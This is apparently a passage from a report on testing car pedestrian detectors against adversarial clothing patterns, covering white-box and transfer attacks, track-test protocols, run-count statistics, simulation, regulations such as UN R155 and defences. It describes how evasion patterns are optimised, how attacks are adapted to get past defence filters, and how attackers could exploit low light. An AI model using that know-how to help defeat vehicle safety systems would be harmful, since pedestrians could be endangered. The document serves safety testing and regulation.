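Failed transfers help estimate the risk from an attacker who downloads a pattern and can't test it, because the attacker's chance of success is roughly the average transfer rate.

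### What each tester can do

A carmaker can attack its own detector using the real weights, threshold and driving footage. It can include the camera's image processing and the tracker in the optimisation, and concentrate the attack on the distances at which the car must start braking. None of this needs a test track, so the carmaker could repeat it for every software release.

If the car has a defence, the maker needs to attack that too. Suppose a filter removes suspicious patterns before the image reaches the detector. A pattern optimised against the detector alone will often trigger the filter, which makes the defence look strong. An adapted attack is optimised both to lower the detector's person score and to avoid triggering the filter. The maker can also check that the attack is working. Allowing a larger pattern should make the attack at least as successful, and a white-box pattern should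 succeed more often than transferred ones. If either check fails, the attack is too weak to support a claim that the car is safe.

An independent laboratory usually has only the car, without access to its perception model. It can partly compensate by developing adversarial patterns against several families of surrogate detectors, such as YOLO, Faster R-CNN, DETR and SSD, and against an open driving model. It also needs to test plain and random patterns as controls.

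*Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao's master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, shows why it is useful to compare attacks with random changes. Gao attacked a traffic-sign detector using only its labels and confidence scores. By the tenth round of adjustments, 60.56% of the results were wrong. On three other detectors, the altered images caused more errors than random changes of the same average size, but the gap was much smaller than on the original detector. Without this comparison, Gao would have overestimated transfer. In another simulation, two patches placed at random on each sign made 20.08% of the results wrong.

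An approval authority can require information that a laboratory can't obtain. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rule on vehicle cybersecurity, obliges makers and suppliers to give authorities enough information for their checks, even if it is a trade secret. The authorities must keep that information confidential, test a vehicle themselves or with the maker, and refuse approval if they don't receive enough information. An authority could therefore ask for white-box test results without making the detector public.

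In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so the regulator doesn't approve them before they go on sale. It can still buy and test cars, or demand records during an investigation.

### A track test, step by step

The outcome that matters is whether the car brakes in time, so a test of a production car should measure that. A sound test on a closed track could proceed as follows:

1. The team records the model year, software version and driver-assistance settings, and prevents updates until the last run.
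2. It uses a soft dummy with moving legs and a realistic radar reflection. If radar saw the dummy less clearly than a real person, the pattern would seem more effective than it is.
3. It makes every shirt from the same fabric in the same cut. Some carry evasion patterns from different surrogate families. The controls are a plain shirt, a random pattern and an evasion pattern cut into squares and shuffled. The shuffled shirt has the same colours as the original, so it helps to separate the effect of the design from the effect of its colours.
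4. It tests several speeds, for example 20, 40 and 60 km/h. In some runs the dummy crosses the road, which turns its side towards the car, and in others it stands facing the car, which shows the whole pattern.
5. It starts in daylight, when the car should nearly always stop for the controls, and measures the light before each run. Overcast and night-time runs form separate tests.
6. It draws the order of the shirts at random, so that changes in the light or the temperature of the brakes don't favour one shirt.
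7. The driver, or a robot, holds the accelerator steady until the car brakes or hits the dummy. Releasing it after a warning can stop an electric car short of the dummy, as the Tesla's runs in AAA's tests showed.
8. The team records any warning, the distance at which braking began and the speed at impact. Someone who doesn't know which shirt the dummy wore analyses the results.

The team should also decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as a failure. Otherwise it could stop as soon as the results looked interesting, or count late braking as a failure for one shirt but not for another.

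### How many runs are enough

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in less than 1% of runs, a team needs about 299 independent runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n successful runs in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A single failure raises the number considerably:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
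|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

At three minutes per run, about the pace of the sign tests by Wang and colleagues, 299 runs would take 15 hours. A team that wanted similar sunlight for every run might need five afternoons.

Runs on the same afternoon share the same weather and the same folds in the shirt, so they aren't fully independent. Suppose the team does its runs in batches of ten, and the outcomes of any two runs in a batch have a correlation of 0.2. The 299 runs would then provide about as much evidence as 107 independent ones. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of about 3%, but not 1%.

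Far fewer runs can reveal a serious weakness. If a car hits the dummy in five of ten runs with the pattern and none of ten with the control, chance alone would produce a difference that large in that direction less than 2% of the time. A laboratory with a limited budget should therefore start by trying many patterns a few times each. A pattern that causes a collision in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of causing at least one in five runs.

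The team then has to retest the promising patterns in fresh runs. If it tried 20 useless patterns, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

The figure of 299 applies to one pattern on one car, with one software version and under the conditions tested. Three hundred clean runs with a weak pattern are not evidence of resistance to a stronger one. To claim general resistance, a maker needs to use white-box attacks to find the strongest patterns, then test on a track whether those patterns affect braking.

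### What simulation can add

Simulation lets a team try thousands of combinations of speed, light and clothing that would be too slow or dangerous to test on a track. It also lets the team see where a failure starts. The team can replace the detector's output with the correct bounding boxes, and if the car then brakes, the detector caused the failure.

The main weakness of simulation is realism. Running 100,000 simulated approaches overnight can give a very precise estimate of the detector's failure rate, but the estimate will still be wrong if the simulated fabric reflects too little light or the simulated camera is too sharp. More runs don't correct these errors. Outside testers also have to run an open detector in the simulator instead of the carmaker's.

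Testers can get closer to the real car in two ways. They can paste adversarial patterns into recorded driving footage, which keeps the real camera images, but the recorded car can't brake in response. A manufacturer can also feed simulated images directly into the car's own computer, which tests the real software but bypasses the camera's lens and sensor.

A team can check a simulator by testing the same few shirts on the track. If the simulator ranks the shirts in the same order as the track runs and predicts where braking starts to within a metre or two, the team can reasonably use it to choose which conditions to test next, but not to replace the track runs.

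New UN rules on automated driving take a similar approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a proposal that requires makers to combine virtual, track and real-road tests. Makers must also monitor the system after sale and document a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system can drive safely.

### What current rules require

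None of the main rules for cars appears to require a test against printed patterns. Some would allow for one, and UN Regulation 155 is probably the best basis for it.

That regulation requires makers to assess a long list of threats, including hacked servers, forged messages and malicious updates, but the list doesn't mention printed patterns or other visual deception. Only two entries mention sensors. One concerns interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and the prescribed remedy is to secure systems that have remote access, which would not stop an attack that uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt. The other concerns physical tampering, such as using a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's reading.

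A maker could argue that the regulation doesn't cover patterned clothing, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". An authority could reply that the maker must also assess "any other relevant risk", and that the regulation already lists manipulating what a sensor records. The authority's reading seems reasonable, but it leaves the decision to each maker and authority. Gao also concluded that the regulation's coverage of attacks on sensors was limited.

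The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, reports in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation corresponds closely to the standard ISO 21434. According to Gao, that standard's general threat analysis method may not capture adversarial attacks well. Security analysts can still include them. For example, a threat report from the French project PRISSMA covers white-box and black-box adversarial examples in a section on threats to machine learning.

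Safety standards leave another gap because they don't clearly cover deliberate attacks on perception. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a car doesn't brake for a person in reflective work clothes. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so if somebody designs a shirt to cause the same failure, a maker can call it a security matter. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors and inadequate outputs of AI components in road vehicles. A maker could treat a missed pedestrian in a patterned shirt as an inadequate output, but the standard's scope doesn't single out deliberate attacks.

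Rules on automatic braking concentrate on ordinary traffic. A consultation draft, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), reproduces UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans. The regulation gives weather and damaged roads as examples of conditions that can prevent systems from achieving the required performance. Its scope and definitions don't mention deliberate deception. An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) would add provisions for vehicles with automated driving, but the summary doesn't mention attacks either.

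The American standard, FMVSS 127, is still some years from taking effect. As amended in 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register), it requires all new light vehicles to have automatic braking that also responds to pedestrians. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers uncertain.

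In November the regulator proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposal open for comment, although its headline presents the extension as settled. The requirements it lists concern ordinary driving scenarios and don't include visual attacks.

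Gao found that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets minimum performance for sensors but doesn't explicitly address their robustness to adversarial attacks. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, relies heavily on traffic scenarios, and Gao found that it doesn't address such attacks thoroughly. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists them as UN Regulation 185. If authorities ask for evidence about evasion patterns, it would fit naturally in the safety case that these rules require.

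The EU's AI Act is unusual in explicitly mentioning adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against these and other inputs designed to make a model err. But the article doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law. The Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so any duty on carmakers would have to come from those rules.

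| Rule or standard | Deliberate visual attacks on perception | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | Not mentioned in the scope or definitions | In force; amendments proposed |
| UN Regulation 155 | Not named, but may count as another relevant risk | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Not explicitly addressed, according to Gao | In force |
| UN rules on automated driving | Could form part of the safety case | Adopted in June 2026 |
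| FMVSS 127 | Not among the requirements NHTSA lists | Compliance due in 2029; delay to 2031 proposed |
| Euro NCAP 2026 protocols | Apparently not; ratings use ordinary crash scenarios | In use; voluntary consumer rating |
| ISO 21448 | Cybersecurity threats excluded | Published in 2022; voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not singled out in the scope | Published in 2024; voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Named, but not directly binding on cars | In force since 2024 |

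Regulators have begun to look at clothing for other reasons. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports that a UN working party set up a new group on emergency braking in January. Canada's representative told the meeting that systems had performed worse with some colours of pedestrian clothing and best with black shirts and blue trousers. The dummies in an earlier IIHS night test wore the same combination. Manufacturers may have tuned their systems to the clothes that test dummies wear, although the Canadian remark alone doesn't establish that.

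The new group's agenda for September included draft requirements for pedestrians at night. If those requirements called for the test dummy to wear different clothes, adding a few patterned shirts would cost little.

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. The maker generates evasion patterns while training the detector and trains it to find the person anyway. The detector may then resist those patterns but not new ones. An attacker can also design patches on a hardened detector and use them against a different one. In some of the set-ups in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, patches made this way transferred better.

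Adversarial training can also make a network worse at its normal task. In an experiment on small photographs, Madry and colleagues (2018) found that it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, while raising accuracy under a strong white-box attack from almost nothing to 45.8%. Later methods have narrowed the gap, and these figures don't apply to pedestrian detection, so a carmaker would need to measure the trade-off on its own data.

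Even a small loss can outweigh the benefit, because nearly all pedestrians wear ordinary clothes. Let q be the share of pedestrians wearing a working pattern, b the reduction in the rate at which the car misses them, and c the increase in the rate at which it misses everyone else. The defence reduces the total number of misses only if:

q × b > (1 − q) × c

Suppose a defence lowers the miss rate by 50 percentage points for pedestrians wearing a pattern that fools the detector, but raises it by 0.1 points for everyone else. It would reduce total misses only if more than about one pedestrian in 500 wore such a pattern. The real share is almost certainly much smaller, so a useful defence must add almost no misses in ordinary driving.

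Another defence looks for the adversarial pattern and covers or removes it before detection. Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences of this general kind in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Training existing defences on more varied patches improved average precision by 15.09%. But attacks adapted to the defences could still substantially bypass them, so a good result against ordinary patches isn't enough to show that a defence is robust.

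False alarms are a particular problem for pattern detection. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 wears an evasion pattern, and a filter catches 95% of these patterns but also flags 1% of ordinary clothes. It would flag about 1,000 ordinary pedestrians for every attacker. If the filter erased whatever it flagged, it could hide people in striped shirts or reflective jackets. It would be safer for the car to treat a flagged pattern as a possible person and slow down, although someone could then use a poster to slow cars.

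Sensor fusion combines several kinds of sensor without changing the camera's detector, so it needn't reduce that detector's accuracy. UN Regulation 155 mentions a similar idea, comparing data from different sources, as a possible remedy for falsified sensor data. The protection depends on whether each sensor can trigger braking on its own. If the car brakes only when the camera and radar agree, an attacker has to fool just one. If either can trigger braking, the attacker has to fool both, but the car will also brake for false alarms from either sensor.

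Adapted attacks have already defeated some sensor combinations. For example, *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* describes a patch that fools detectors that use ordinary and infrared images together. Both images came from cameras, so the result doesn't show that a patch could defeat radar or lidar. A maker that relies on radar should still test the complete system, since radar didn't prevent every failure with reflective strips in the IIHS tests.

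### Should these attacks have priority?

Carmakers have a good case for working on other problems first. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models found that automatic braking still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. Pedestrians encounter darkness, rain and parked vans every day, while nobody appears to have documented a crash caused by an evasion pattern. *AdvReal* distinguishes natural risks from adversarial ones, and cites earlier research suggesting that patches may be less of a threat than people had believed.

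The attacker's motives also matter. A person who wears an evasion pattern mainly endangers themselves, and somebody who wants to hurt others has simpler methods, such as removing a stop sign. Better resistance to attacks could also make cars brake unnecessarily more often. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained that overpass shadows set off automatic braking. At the UN meeting in January, the representative of OICA, the international carmakers' association, warned that expanding the tests could increase false positives.

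The main reply is that attacks, unlike rain, don't occur at a fixed rate. If somebody published a pattern that worked on a popular car, shirts with that pattern could be on sale within days, as happened with the 2019 patch, and every car with the same software would be vulnerable. An attacker can also use a pattern in the conditions where a car performs worst, such as darkness. A victim might not even know what the pattern does, having bought the shirt for its design or received it as a gift.

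Adversarial tests can also uncover ordinary faults. A detector that misses people in a shirt designed to fool it may also miss some people in unusual everyday shirts, and searching for the worst pattern may reveal which colours or shapes cause trouble. This argument is plausible, but it would be stronger if a manufacturer had shown that fixing such a weakness reduced misses in normal driving.

On present evidence, darkness, rain and occlusion deserve most of the money and track time. Safety groups already think regulators are moving too slowly on ordinary pedestrian braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the proposed extension of the American deadline "an unnecessary delay". But adversarial tests need few extra resources, because makers can run white-box tests on a computer, and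 a laboratory that already has a dummy on a track can dress it in a shirt with an adversarial pattern. The low probability of an attack is a good reason to limit spending on defences, especially those that reduce accuracy in ordinary conditions, but a much weaker reason not to test at all.
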